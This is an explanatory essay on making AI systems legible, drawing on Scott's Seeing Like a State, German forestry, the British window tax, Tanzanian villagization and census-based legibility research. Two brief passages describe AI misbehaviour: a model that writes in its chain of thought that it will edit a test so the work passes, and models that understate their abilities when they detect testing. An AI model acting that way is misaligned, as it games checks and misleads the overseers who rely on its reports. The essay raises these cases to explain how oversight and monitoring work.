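# Requiring AI to be legible: what it buys, what it costs and what history shows

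## What does legibility mean, and what is being asked of AI?

Legibility is how easily an outsider with authority can identify, measure and compare what they govern. The political scientist James C. Scott gave the word this meaning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of how governments came to know their populations and why some of their grandest schemes went so badly. A village with surnames, numbered houses and surveyed fields is legible to a tax collector who has never been there. Without written records, a village is illegible to him, even if it seems orderly to its residents, who all know who farms what.

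Governments, auditors and researchers now similarly want artificial intelligence systems whose workings a person can follow, which firms build and document to common standards, and which outsiders can inspect. A rule that requires this is a legibility requirement. Scott's history gives a reason to examine such rules carefully, because the states he studied often damaged the things they simplified to make them easier to see.

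### Legible to a particular viewer

Scott sums up the idea as "legibility is a condition of manipulation". He uses "manipulation" neutrally, to cover vaccinating a population as well as taxing or conscripting it. To do any of these, officials need units they can see and count, and the deeper the intervention, the more they need to know. A health ministry that wants every child vaccinated must know more about how a village works than a king who only takes a few carts of grain.

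To produce this knowledge, officials settle on a common unit, such as the hectare or the permanent surname. They sort every case into the resulting classes and then add up the classes. The totals can reveal things that nobody knew locally, such as how tuberculosis varies with income across a city. But the resulting table records nothing about each case except its class.

Legibility also "implies a viewer whose place is central and whose vision is synoptic", meaning someone who sees the whole at once. Scott's 2010 Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above*, illustrates this with a small road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Each name tells locals where the road goes, which is what they most need to know. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so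 if an injured driver tells an ambulance dispatcher "I'm on the Durham Road", the dispatcher can't tell which road that is. The state calls it Route 77, a number no other state road has, so the dispatcher can find it.

Whether a system is legible depends on who has to read it, so a question about legibility needs to specify the reader. Local road names work for people who already know the area, while a road number works for a stranger who has to handle every road in the state.

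### Three demands on AI

Suppose a welfare office uses software to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud. An outsider might demand that the software be interpretable, standardized or auditable, and people often treat these demands as the same.

Software is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output. The office might use a short decision tree that flags a claim for checking if the claimant has moved in the past year and the declared income differs from the tax record by more than a tenth. A caseworker could trace any flag back through those two conditions.

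Standardization means that firms build, test or document their systems in the same way, so that outsiders can compare them. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026), a paper on how institutions coordinate, organizations that follow the standard must control how they document an AI system throughout its life. Two vendors with very different software would then have comparable documents.

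A system is auditable if an outside party can check it against a standard, using records, tests or access. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) draws on financial auditing to argue that governments should mandate audits of AI by professional auditors. At the welfare office, an auditor might take the claims flagged last year, rerun them through the same version of the software, and compare error rates between groups of claimants.

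A system can easily meet one of these demands and fail the others. Suppose one manager keeps the decision tree in a spreadsheet and overwrites it every month. Anyone can read it, but nobody can establish which rule flagged a family in March. Suppose the office then switches to a large neural network and stores every input, output and software version in a log that nobody can alter. An auditor can reconstruct each decision but still not know why the network made it. A vendor might also fill in every standard form for a system that no one can understand, and refuse outsiders any access to it.

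*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists auditability and legibility as separate principles for AI agents, systems that act as well as answer, for instance by running code. Auditability concerns whether someone can reconstruct and verify what an agent did, and legibility concerns whether people can understand it. Scott uses "legibility" more broadly, to cover all three demands.

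*Civilizational Metamaterials* distinguishes checking whether a process followed its protocol from judging whether the decision was wise. Even a clean audit can leave the second, more important question open. A bank can prove that it compared every customer with a watchlist, but judging whether it should have closed a particular account takes recorded reasons, critical review and some tracking of outcomes.

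### Why large neural networks are hard to read

A neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, does a long series of arithmetic steps, grouped into layers. In a simple version, each layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of numbers *W* called weights, adds another list *b*, and applies a function σ, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result, σ(*Wx* + *b*), is the input to the next layer.

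Training, rather than a programmer, sets a network's weights. It starts from random values, runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a huge number of repetitions the network works, often very well. But it contains no line that reads "if the claimant has moved house". Whatever serves as such a rule is usually spread across many weights, and each weight contributes to many such patterns. Even if a firm published all the weights, which number in the billions for a large model, a reader would understand almost nothing from them.

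*When the government conducts meticulous scrutiny, the common folk will become devious*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes neural networks as grown more than designed and suggests that people may never be able to explain them perfectly. That may be too pessimistic, since researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. A regulator also might not need a perfect explanation.

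An office that wants reasons for its decisions has two options. It can use an interpretable model, like the decision tree, in which a person can read the structure that produced the decision. Or it can keep the opaque network and add a post-hoc explanation, an account produced afterwards. One common technique is to run the network on many cases similar to the one in question and then fit a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs and serves as the explanation.

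This can go wrong even when everyone is honest. If the imitation matches the network in 95 cases out of 100, in the other five it explains a decision the network did not make. It can also match for the wrong reason. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) mentions the use of a phone's average battery level to predict whether its owner will repay a loan. Suppose a network relies on battery level, but the explanatory model uses only income. If the two are closely correlated, the explanation will fit the network's decisions well. A rejected applicant who is told that her income was too low could then earn more, reapply and be rejected again. Engineers still find such techniques useful for troubleshooting, but that is less demanding than telling an applicant why a lender refused her.

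Many language models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A language model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the working can shape the answer in a way that an explanation written afterwards cannot. A model asked to repair a program might write that the test is hard to pass and that it will edit the test instead. A supervisor who reads this can catch the cheating without examining the model's weights. But the model does a great deal of arithmetic to produce each word, and the chain of thought is not guaranteed to show the important part of it. Researchers use the term monitorability for how far someone can understand and check a model's behaviour from its chain of thought.

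### Four viewers

A regulator oversees hundreds of systems and doesn't have time to read a full account of each. She needs information she can compare across them, such as incident counts, test scores and forms with the same headings. An auditor examines one system at a time in depth, and needs old versions, logs and permission to run tests. An operator, who might be a nurse or a caseworker, has perhaps a minute to decide whether to trust a particular output, and needs to know how to override it.

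People affected by an AI tool's decisions need a different kind of legibility. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes testing whether ordinary people can find the rules, understand what the tool does in their own lives, and foresee outcomes well enough to act. Its suggestions include a plain-language rulebook, a dated log of changes, and a single public register with a permanent location. These would not satisfy an auditor, whose own material would be little use to a claimant and might be unsafe to share. Bengio and colleagues point out that detailed logs of an AI agent's activity can contain sensitive user data and so become targets for attackers. They describe secured internal logs and a simpler ledger of actions for users as separate layers.

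Some systems are opaque both to the people who operate them and to the people they affect. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which some families went bankrupt, the tax authorities relied on a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. When parents challenged the results, officials said they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

Of these four, the regulator comes closest to Scott's central viewer. The claimant is usually one of the people being viewed. Farrell and Fourcade argue that machine learning does much of what the filing cabinet once did for bureaucracies, sorting people into categories that an organization can act on, but less visibly. Anyone who looked at a map could see that American lenders were refusing to lend in mostly Black neighbourhoods. An individual credit score is much harder to understand or organize against. So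 a legibility requirement for AI often aims to make a sorting system visible to the state, which may do little for the people being sorted.

Visibility also falls short of accountability. It provides information, but accountability also requires a body that can question an agency, demand a justification and impose consequences. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) applies Scott's work to public consultation over AI and finds that agencies carefully record the public's views and then proceed as before. It analyses 22 documents about three American cases: a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police surveillance project in Detroit, and Oakland's ordinance on surveillance technology. Agencies counted attendance, coded feedback and filed compliance records, but they had no category for a demand not to deploy the system at all. Detroit's process was fully documented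 and changed nothing, and one organizer there, Tawana Petty, described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of it. Oakland did somewhat better under one of the strongest such laws in the country. Pandey and Saxena chose the cases to show different forms of the problem, so their study explains how consultation can fail to change anything, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### When measuring changes the thing measured

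A bad legibility requirement can do worse than waste paper if, as Scott claims, states change what they measure. Revolutionary France taxed houses by their windows and doors, so that an assessor could estimate a house's size by walking around it. Peasants then built and renovated with as few openings as they could. The tax lasted until 1917, and Scott says the harm to rural health went on for more than a century. He calls this effect of measurement a "fiscal Heisenberg principle", after the physicist associated with the idea that observing a thing can disturb it.

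Officials can also deliberately change what they monitor. Scott argues that modern states tried to create populations and landscapes that were easy to monitor, as when German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species.

Requiring AI to be legible might change how firms build it. A firm could choose a simpler model than it would otherwise have built, and lose accuracy. It could train its model to write reasoning that pleases inspectors, and end up with text that is easier to read but reveals less. It could also tune a system to the auditors' tests. Whether firms do these things, and how much is lost when they do, are empirical questions.

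Such changes can also be improvements. Scott gives the example of the beehive. Harvesting honey from an old straw hive often meant destroying the colony. The modern hive has removable frames and a barrier that keeps the queen from laying eggs among the honey, so a beekeeper can inspect the colony and leave it enough food for the winter. People redesigned the hive for an outsider's convenience, but the bees also survive the harvest more often. An AI rule could likewise bring benefits, as the modern hive did, or do harm, as the window tax did.

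### Where the analogy is weak

An AI model, unlike a village, is an artefact that a firm built. Scott stresses that most states are younger than the societies they administer, so officials met customs and land rights that had developed without them and had some claim on their respect. A model has no customs, and no family loses its land if a rule forces a firm to retrain it. The firm can keep a copy of the old version, and a regulator can run the same test on identical copies a thousand times, whereas nobody could rerun Soviet collectivization under different conditions.

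The balance of power differs too. Scott thought that full-scale disaster required four things together: administrative simplification, an authoritarian state, a society too weak to resist, and "high modernism", his term for overconfidence that planners can redesign society from above on scientific principles. He considered simplification by itself an ordinary tool of government. A regulator has far less power over a rich AI company than Stalin had over the peasantry. In some cases the company looks more like the one imposing simplification than the one subjected to it, since Scott held that large-scale capitalism simplifies and standardizes as much as the state does when that is profitable.

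These differences weaken the analogy but don't refute it. The villagers in Scott's cases responded to measurement, and AI firms can too, much as the French householder did with his windows. The models may also respond, and Bengio and colleagues' research priorities include evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its abilities. And if Hyperdimensional is right that nobody designed the inner order of a neural network, a developer who simplifies one to suit an inspector is, like the forester, rearranging something he doesn't fully understand.

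AI systems also operate inside hospitals, welfare offices and police departments, where staff rely on what Scott calls metis, practical knowledge that comes from experience and is hard to write down as rules. A requirement to document and standardize an AI system can standardize the work around it too, and in those cases the comparison with Scott's villages is much closer.

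## What did states gain and lose when they simplified what they governed?

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony worked out how to measure a forest well enough to predict its income. Foresters then replanted many forests to make them easier to measure and manage. Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* with this case and treats it as a pattern for what states later did to farms, cities and villages, so much of his argument depends on whether he is right about it. The evidence supports his account of the gains well, but it is more mixed on the losses than he suggests.

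### Measuring a forest, then rebuilding it

Officials in a prince's treasury wanted to know one number about his forests, the income from the timber he could sell each year. They had reason to worry about it, because heavy felling had degraded many of the old oak, beech and linden forests, and a shortage of firewood might drive peasants to mass poaching. The income was also hard to predict. If trees took eighty years to mature, foresters usually divided the forest into eighty roughly equal plots and cut one a year, but some plots held far more good timber than others.

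Johann Gottlieb Beckmann started with a carefully surveyed sample plot. His assistants walked through it side by side, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size class of tree, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant had set out with a known number of nails, so they could find the number of trees in each class by subtracting the nails left over. Mathematicians then treated the trunk as a cone to work out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each class held, and checked their answers against real trees. By this method, a trunk 30 metres tall and 40 centimetres across at the base holds π × 0.2² × 30 / 3, or about 1.26 cubic metres.

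If a plot of area *a* contains *n*₁ trees of volume *v*₁, *n*₂ trees of volume *v*₂ and so on, and the plot is typical, a forest of area *A* should hold about (*A*/*a*) × (*n*₁*v*₁ + … + *n*₅*v*₅) of wood. Foresters then compiled tables of the volume and growth to expect from trees of a given size and age under normal conditions. With these tables and a few field checks, an official could estimate how much to cut each year without depleting the stock, even in a forest he had never walked through.

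The tables left out almost everything the treasury couldn't sell, such as grazing, leaves for fodder, bark for medicine, and most of the animals. The omission alone did no harm, because it didn't change the forest itself.

But foresters then changed the forest to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts all at once in straight rows. They favoured the Norway spruce, which is hardy and grows fast. Crews with little training could manage a forest by following written rules, and merchants could buy logs of uniform size. Foresters could also run something close to a controlled experiment by varying the fertilizer on otherwise similar stands.

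The difference between measuring a forest and replanting it matters for AI too. An auditor who estimates a model's error rate from a sample of its decisions is measuring, as Beckmann did with his nails, and leaves the model unchanged. A rule that leads firms to build different models because they are easier to audit is more like replanting.

The replanting paid very well at first. The new forests reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply, earned more from the same land and were ready to harvest sooner. Foresters had planted spruce to restore worn-out mixed forests, but the first crop was so profitable that few went back to mixed planting. One crop might take eighty years to mature, so the success lasted for nearly a century, and forestry schools across Europe and the United States adopted the German approach. Peasants were worse off from the start, because a spruce plantation offered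 them little grazing, food or medicine. Many still grazed animals and took firewood there, since nobody could police a large forest.

### Did the forests die?

Scott writes that the problems appeared with the second crop of trees. The first spruces had grown well partly because they drew on soil that the old forest had built up. Foresters had since cleared away the dead wood and litter that enrich the soil, so the next generation had less to draw on. The clearing also removed the homes of many birds and insects. Trees of a single species and age were more likely to fall together in a storm, and, like uniform maize, they fed huge outbreaks of the pests that specialize in them. According to a forestry source that Scott quotes, production fell by 20 to 30 percent after two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters tried to repair the damage by putting up nest boxes and bringing in ant colonies,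 which local schoolchildren looked after.

Scott adds that a new word, *Waldsterben* or "forest death", entered German to describe the worst cases. This is misleading, because the word became famous in West Germany in the early 1980s as a name for damage that scientists and newspapers blamed mainly on air pollution.

The timing of that damage fits pollution better than it fits worn-out soil. Pretzsch (1999), in *Waldwachstum im Wandel* ("Changes in Forest Growth"), traces the German debate to the mid-1970s, when foresters found severe damage to spruce in the uplands. In northern and eastern Bavaria, researchers compared more than 500 spruces and found that those losing their needles had grown less than healthy ones, by up to 70 percent. The slowdown mostly began in the 1970s, around the time of the "tall-chimney policy", under which industry built higher stacks that carried smoke further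 away. The coincidence doesn't prove that smoke was the cause. But if a first crop had exhausted the soil, the slowdown should have begun in different decades, depending on when foresters had planted each stand. A lack of diversity also can't easily explain why silver fir declined from the 1950s, in some places in mixed mountain forests where it grew beside spruce and beech.

Older evidence suits Scott's argument better. Wiedemann (1925), in *Zuwachsrückgang und Wuchsstockungen der Fichte in den mittleren und unteren Höhenlagen*, studied declining and stalled growth in spruce at the middle and lower elevations of Saxony's state forests. He did the work for the Saxon finance ministry, half a century before the West German alarm. So by the 1920s spruce was in trouble in one of the birthplaces of scientific forestry, and the finance ministry had noticed. The elevations matter because spruce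 in central Europe is naturally more of a mountain tree. Richard Plochmann, a forester whom Scott quotes, says that trees weaken when planted in pure stands outside their natural habitat.

Timber growth did not collapse in general. Pretzsch compared the growth of Bavarian forests between 1971 and 1987 with the standard yield tables. Spruce and fir grew by 12.6 cubic metres per hectare a year, 31 percent more than the 9.6 in the tables. Pine and larch exceeded the tables by 43 percent, oak by 27 percent and beech by 12 percent. On 27 spruce plots near the Alps, where records go back to 1882, the trees grew in height about as fast as the tables predicted until the 1950s, and then up to three times as fast. Pretzsch thinks a warmer climate and a longer growing season are the likely reasons. He also concludes that the tables had serious faults. The official figures no longer matched the forest,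 this time because they were too low.

Spruce is still the fastest-growing of Germany's widespread trees. *Timber increment at a high level*, from the national forest inventory (Bundeswaldinventur), reports annual growth of 15.3 cubic metres per hectare for spruce and 10.3 for beech. Even if spruce growth fell by another 30 percent, it would be 10.7, slightly more than beech. The comparison is crude because the two species often grow on different sites and differ in age, and their timber differs in value per cubic metre. Still, it helps explain why owners kept planting spruce after they knew about its problems.

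Pretzsch himself, though, warns against inferring from normal tree growth that an ecosystem is undamaged. Pretzsch, Ammer and colleagues (2020), in *Zuwachsniveau, Zuwachstrend und episodische Zuwachseinbrüche*, describe forests that grow faster than they used to but slow abruptly in dry years such as 2003, 2015 and 2018. A treasury that looked only at average yield would miss these slowdowns. The paper cites a ranking in which spruce growth falls most in a drought and oak growth least.

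Like Scott, the forest historians Hölzl and Oosthoek describe modern forestry, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, as a way to control land and people as well as to harness resources. But they also describe a "forest transition", in which a country's forest cover shrinks, then grows again after modern forestry arrives. The German states went through this transition early. Foresters can't take all the credit, since the recovery generally came with industrialization and the growth of cities. Hölzl and Oosthoek also note that older histories, which developed within forestry itself, often presented scientific forestry as the necessary answer to over-exploitation, an account that deserves as much suspicion as Scott's.

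The foresters were also planning for the long run from the start, though Scott's parable could leave the impression that they thought only of quick profit. *Three hundred years* (2013), an article in a journal of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, dates the scientific approach to 1713, about half a century earlier than Scott does. That year, Hans Carl von Carlowitz published a book that called for a stable and sustained use of wood and contained the first documented use of the German word for sustainability. The foresters who planted spruce wanted the yield to last, but they failed in some places because they had left out things whose importance nobody yet understood, such as what dead wood does for soil.

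So the evidence supports a weaker version of Scott's case. Simplified forests produced a great deal of wood and still do. But villagers lost much of what they had used the forest for, and the forests declined on some sites and became more exposed to storms, pests and drought.

### The window tax

Taxpayers, unlike trees, can change their behaviour in response to being counted. Britain taxed windows from 1696 to 1851, and the effects are much better documented than those of the similar French tax on doors and windows mentioned in the previous section.

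A state that can't measure its subjects' wealth still has to raise money, sometimes by brutal means. Scott cites research on seventeenth-century France which found that no community paid more than a third of what it owed under the main land tax. The crown made up the difference by imposing forced loans, selling offices, and lodging troops in towns, some of which were ruined as a result. A tax that assessors could apply consistently was therefore attractive.

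*The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) explains why England chose to tax windows. An earlier tax, introduced in 1662, charged two shillings for every hearth and stove. Collectors had to enter people's homes to count them, which people hated. Windows could be counted from the street. Parliament used them to estimate a house's value, and used the house's value to estimate its owner's wealth. Even before anyone reacted to the tax, the number of windows was a poor guide to a house's value. Adam Smith pointed out that a country house renting for £10 might have more windows than a London house renting for £500.

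The design made things worse. Under the rates that Parliament set in 1747, crossing a threshold raised the tax on every window in the house:

| Windows | Rate per window | Yearly window tax |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | none |
| 10 | 6 pence | 5 shillings |
| 14 | 6 pence | 7 shillings |
| 15 | 9 pence | 11 shillings 3 pence |
| 19 | 9 pence | 14 shillings 3 pence |
| 20 | 12 pence (1 shilling) | 20 shillings (£1) |

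The tenth window therefore cost its owner five shillings a year in tax. The tax on a house with twenty windows came to more than a twentieth of the average income, which was a little under £20 a year.

Suppose a family would have eleven windows if there were no tax. Each year the tenth is worth 20 pence more to them than it costs, and the eleventh is worth 10 pence more. If they keep both, they owe 66 pence in tax. If they brick up both, they lose 30 pence of benefit and owe nothing, so they do. The treasury collects nothing from them, yet they are 30 pence worse off. Economists call such a loss, which no one else gains, excess burden or deadweight loss. In general, a family will stop at the threshold when the tax on all its windows would be more than the benefit it would lose without the extra ones.

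If people reasoned this way, there should have been unusually many houses with exactly 9, 14 or 19 windows. To test this, Oates and Schwab collected local tax records, including records from 1747 to 1757 for nearly 500 homes. They conclude that the tax caused "obvious and costly misallocations of resources", but call their measure of the total loss rough.

Witnesses at the time also described people reducing their windows to avoid the tax. The president of the Carpenters' Society in London told Parliament that people in nearly every house on one street in Soho had hired him to do this. When the government tripled the rates in 1797, people blocked up thousands of windows the next day and chalked on some of them "Lighten our darkness we beseech thee, O Pitt!", addressed to the prime minister. Officials also had to decide what counted as a window, and a Cambridge professor paid tax on a hole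 in the wall of his coal cellar.

Much of the harm from the window tax fell on people who had no say in it. Parliament taxed a city tenement as a single house and charged the landlord, who could save money by blocking the windows that gave his tenants light and air. John Heysham, a doctor in Carlisle, traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people in 1781 to a house where six poor families lived behind blocked windows. His explanation may have been wrong, since typhus spreads through lice. But doctors kept reporting that the tax damaged health, and medical officers petitioned for its abolition in 1846. Parliament repealed it in 1851.

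The treasury couldn't have seen this damage in its own figures. Scott notes that when French householders blocked their windows, the state could recover the lost money by charging more for each remaining one. Revenue would look healthy, while householders would have even more reason to block windows. The thresholds were a separate mistake. If Parliament had taxed only the windows above nine, the tenth would have cost sixpence and many more families would have kept it. An AI law that imposes all its duties at once on models above a certain size would give developers a similar reason to stop just below that size.

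### Moving people into villages

The Tanzanian government tried something far more drastic. From the late 1960s, President Julius Nyerere encouraged scattered farming families to form villages, where the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water and the villagers could farm together. Too few people moved voluntarily, so in 1973 he made moving compulsory. Over the next three years officials, soldiers and party militia moved at least five million people, by the usual estimate. They loaded families' belongings onto trucks and sometimes burned the old houses so nobody could go back.

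Many farmers ended up a long walk from their fields, or on land they didn't know. Officials often chose sites because they were near a road, even where the soil or water supply was poor. Food production fell and grain imports rose sharply in the mid-1970s. Scott ranks the campaign among the great human tragedies of the twentieth century, and blames planners who ignored what local farmers knew.

Tanzania had other problems besides villagization in those years. A severe drought struck in 1973 and 1974, just as the world oil price soared. State crop-buying agencies also paid farmers so little that many had no reason to grow more than they needed. In a 2001 review of Scott's book, the political scientist Russell Hardin similarly argued that collective farming failed because it gave people bad incentives, rather than because it ignored local knowledge.

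Knowledge and incentives probably both matter, since it seems unlikely that strangers to the land would farm it well just because they could keep the profits, or that experienced farmers would do well on their old fields at terrible prices. In Tanzania the government damaged both at once, so we can't tell from the fall in food production how much harm came from making people easier to administer. The loss of homes is easier to attribute, because the campaign caused it directly.

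### When simplification becomes a disaster

Tanzania comes close to meeting all four of Scott's conditions for a full-scale disaster. These are simplification that gives a government the capacity to remake society, a high-modernist ideology that makes it want to, an authoritarian state determined to use force, and a society too weak to resist.

Scott describes high modernism, the least familiar of these, as a faith that borrowed the authority of science without the scepticism. Its followers tended to judge order by eye, and thought that an efficient village or farm should look neat and geometrical. When their plans ran into trouble, they often retreated to model villages and farms, which were small enough to control. The ideology also suited officials' interests, because big dams, large farms and grid cities made it easier to run things from the centre. Scott finds it on both the left and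 the right, and thinks it peaked with the economic mobilization of the First World War. But it could lead to useful reforms where planners had to bargain with organized citizens.

The fourth condition, whether people can resist, can decide whether a project succeeds. In 1427 the rulers of Florence tried to record the names, ages and wealth of everyone in their territory. Most people had no family name. About a third of households in the city gave a second name, but only a tenth did in the countryside. People saw that the state wanted their money and their men, and they stalled until the project failed.

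Britain's window tax, by contrast, met only the first condition. Parliament had no plan to redesign society, and people were free to complain. Their complaints eventually got the tax repealed, 155 years after it began. The four conditions may separate catastrophes from ordinary policy failures, but ordinary failures still do harm. In democracies, the realistic danger from AI regulation is a badly chosen measure that stays in force for a long time.

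The political scientist David Laitin objected that Scott could pick confirming cases from all of history and made little effort to weigh the others. Studying only disasters can suggest what they have in common, but not how often ambitious planning goes wrong. For that, Scott would need cases where some of his conditions for disaster were missing. He had drafted a chapter on one, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge American development scheme that he calls the country's high-modernist experiment. The chapter would have shown what happens when such planners work in a democracy, but he cut it to shorten the book.

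### What the rules leave out

The four conditions explain why a government would impose a bad plan. Scott argues that such plans fail because any written plan leaves out things people need to know to make it work. His best evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees do only what the rulebook requires. Production can almost stop, because the workplace relies on shortcuts and improvisations that nobody has written down.

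Scott calls such know-how metis. It is hard to put into written rules because it depends on noticing what is different about each case. The spruce forests reduced the need for it, because a crew with written instructions could look after rows of identical trees, whereas managing an old mixed forest took judgement. That saved money, but the work no longer trained people to deal with anything unusual.

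Scott's claim about metis, or practical knowledge, is more limited than his critics sometimes assume. He says formal schemes can't work without some of it, but one can accept this and still think formal schemes are often worth having. He also accepts that practical knowledge can be linked to domination and exclusion, since a guild may guard its skills to keep outsiders poor.

Practical knowledge can also be wrong, or aimed at something else. The fact that peasant communities lasted for centuries doesn't prove that they knew how to look after the land. In *Errors*, the introduction to a book on farming in early modern Europe, a historian recalls starting out with the mistaken assumption that peasants were highly preoccupied with sustainability. The German forests were in poor condition before the scientific foresters got to them, partly because of unplanned felling. When a rule conflicts with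 local practice, that is a reason to find out why people do things that way, but it isn't enough to show that the rule is bad.

### Objections, and Scott's replies

The most useful criticism of Scott comes from three commentators' responses to his essay in a 2010 Cato Unbound exchange. The economist Brad DeLong argued that being invisible to the state can leave people at the mercy of someone worse. He cited the Roman emperor Justinian, who complained in 542 that landowners were hiring away soldiers the state had trained and paid for, and using them as private enforcers. Flavius Apion was one of the great landlords of the time. In a surviving letter, his tenant Anoup, who had fallen into debt after his cattle died, begged him for mercy and called himself a slave, though he wasn't one.

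The emperor couldn't see what was going on in the countryside, but that doesn't seem to have made Anoup free. DeLong concludes that local arrangements only sometimes protect people from an overbearing state. A state that can't see its society can't restrain bandits or local bosses. But he doesn't think seeing is enough, because states that could see their societies and states that couldn't have both been bad at controlling their own officials. Apion himself headed Justinian's bureaucracy for a time.

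This is a strong objection, and it also applies to AI. If no outsider can inspect a lender's software, rejected applicants have to rely on the lender's goodwill, much as Anoup relied on Apion's.

Donald Boudreaux, another economist, stressed how much strangers gain from common standards. American lenders use Social Security numbers to identify borrowers they have never met, which makes it easier for people to get credit. This benefit was a by-product, since the government created the numbers to run a pension system. Boudreaux, a libertarian, dislikes that system and admits he doesn't know whether the benefit outweighs the system's drawbacks. He suspects that private firms would have invented something similar. He also questions the libertarian view that people are freer when the state knows little about them, asking why free markets didn't flourish under medieval kings who knew almost nothing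 about their subjects.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology policy, thinks Boudreaux confused standardization with coercion. The internet is highly standardized, since every computer on it needs an address in a common format. But most networks joined because it was useful to them, and the system makes people easy to find only if they want to be found. Voluntary standards also compete, so a bad one can lose. Lee sees the danger in standards that nobody can escape, including those that private companies impose with the law's help. Film studios, for example, used their legal power over DVD players to stop viewers from skipping advertisements.

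Lee's distinction is helpful, but it has a drawback that he partly acknowledges. He says voluntary standards tend to be less useful for things like collecting taxes, because people adopt them only as far as it suits them. Safety inspection has the same problem, since a company with something to hide has the least reason to volunteer for a standard that would expose it.

Scott accepted much of this and agreed that standardization can bring huge gains in wealth and freedom. Revolutionary France replaced the medieval estates with a standard citizen who had equal rights. He called that a great emancipation, although it also made it possible to conscript people for Napoleon's wars. He replied that coercion comes in degrees. When the Dutch reached Batavia, now Jakarta, they sorted a mixed group of people into a category called "Chinese" and gave them their own courts, schools and headmen. After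 about sixty years, people were living by a label that had been largely fictitious at first. Language is at the other extreme because, although it's highly standardized, academies can't control it and any speaker can add to it. Scott suggested that libertarians should want institutions that work more like languages and less like markets.

Scott was less willing to trust markets, because companies can use their wealth to get the laws they want, and a free choice doesn't mean much to someone who has to sell a kidney to buy food. The political theorist Jacob Levy, in a letter to the same exchange, had warned him against equating market pressure with state force. A high price for land may push a farmer to sell, but that is very different from what the army did to American Indians. Levy's point is fair, and Scott's idea that coercion comes in degrees leaves room for it.

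Scott concluded that whether legibility is good or bad depends on what people use it for. His own cases suggest that this is incomplete. The foresters wanted a lasting supply of wood, and Parliament wanted a tax that rose with wealth and kept collectors out of people's homes. These aims were reasonable, but harm came from what the measures left out and from what people did once the measures had consequences.

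## When has making a system legible paid off?

Scott mostly studied schemes that failed, but political scientists have since compared what a wide range of states know with what they achieve. More legible states generally do better, though it is hard to tell how much of this is due to legibility. Death registration in Victorian London and safety regulation in commercial aviation give clearer evidence, because in both cases we can trace particular facts from the record to a decision.

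### What states know and what they achieve

The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang measured legibility using the ages recorded in censuses. If every age were accurate, about a tenth would end in each digit. But people without a birth certificate often give a round number, and a census-taker who can't reach a remote household may guess. A census with far too many people aged 30, 35 or 40 therefore suggests that the state has little contact with its population. *The Art of Counting the Governed* (2013) applied an early version of the measure to more than 75 countries. Lee and Zhang's main study, *Legibility and State Capacity*, followed in 2017.

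They used the Myers index, a standard tool in demography. If *p*₀ is the percentage of ages that end in 0, *p*₁ the percentage that end in 1, and so on, the index is

*M* = ½ × (|*p*₀ − 10| + |*p*₁ − 10| + … + |*p*₉ − 10|)

Suppose 18 percent of ages end in 0, 18 percent in 5, and 8 percent in each of the other eight digits. Then *M* is ½ × (8 + 8 + 8 × 2), or 16, so at least 16 percent of people would need a different last digit to make all ten digits equally common. Because some people die each year, even perfect data would usually contain more 30-year-olds than 39-year-olds, so the full method averages over ten overlapping age ranges. Lee and Zhang subtracted the result from 90, the highest possible value, so that a higher score means a more legible population.

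Lee and Zhang scored 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012 for their 2017 article, according to Knowt's study notes, *Lee, Zhang*. Their scores (*M*) ranged from almost zero in Canada in 1991 to about 46 in Pakistan in 1973. They then compared legibility with income tax collection in the regions of 12 countries, including Brazil, India and Turkey. By the lower of their two estimates, a region one standard deviation more legible collected about a tenth of a standard deviation more tax. For the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, that would have meant roughly $320 million on top of the $2.3 billion it collected in 2012. In a separate comparison of up to 111 countries, the more legible ones had lower infant mortality, higher literacy and more children in primary school.

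Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023), in *No taxation without informational foundation*, combined the same scores with national tax data from 1980 onwards, usually for 40 to 60 countries in each decade. A country one standard deviation more legible collected an extra 3.1 percent of GDP in tax. As they expected, legibility had no clear link with revenue from natural resources, which a government can collect without knowing much about its citizens. However, they had data on resource revenue for only 22 countries. Surprisingly, they also found no clear link with personal income tax, which ought to depend heavily on such knowledge. They suggest that many developing countries collect too little of it for a link to show up.

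These correlations don't show that legibility caused the better results, and Lee and Zhang call their findings suggestive. A state that can collect accurate ages in every village probably also has decent roads and competent officials. The result for literacy is especially hard to interpret because people who went to school are more likely to know when they were born.

In *The Lay of the Land*, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020) went much further back, studying 85 states since 1789. They measured "information capacity", a state's ability to collect and process information about its territory and population, by recording whether each state had a reliable regular census, statistical yearbooks, a civil register, a population register and a statistical agency. They combined these into one index using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability from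 which questions the pupil got right, allowing for how hard each question was. The index mostly captures which institutions a state had. A state can run a statistical office and still get its citizens' ages wrong, which Lee and Zhang's measure would detect.

Brambor and colleagues found that information capacity tended to be higher where states had extended the vote, but not where political competition had increased. Perhaps governments learn more about people once those people can make demands of them. But something else, such as industrialization, could have led to both record-keeping and wider voting.

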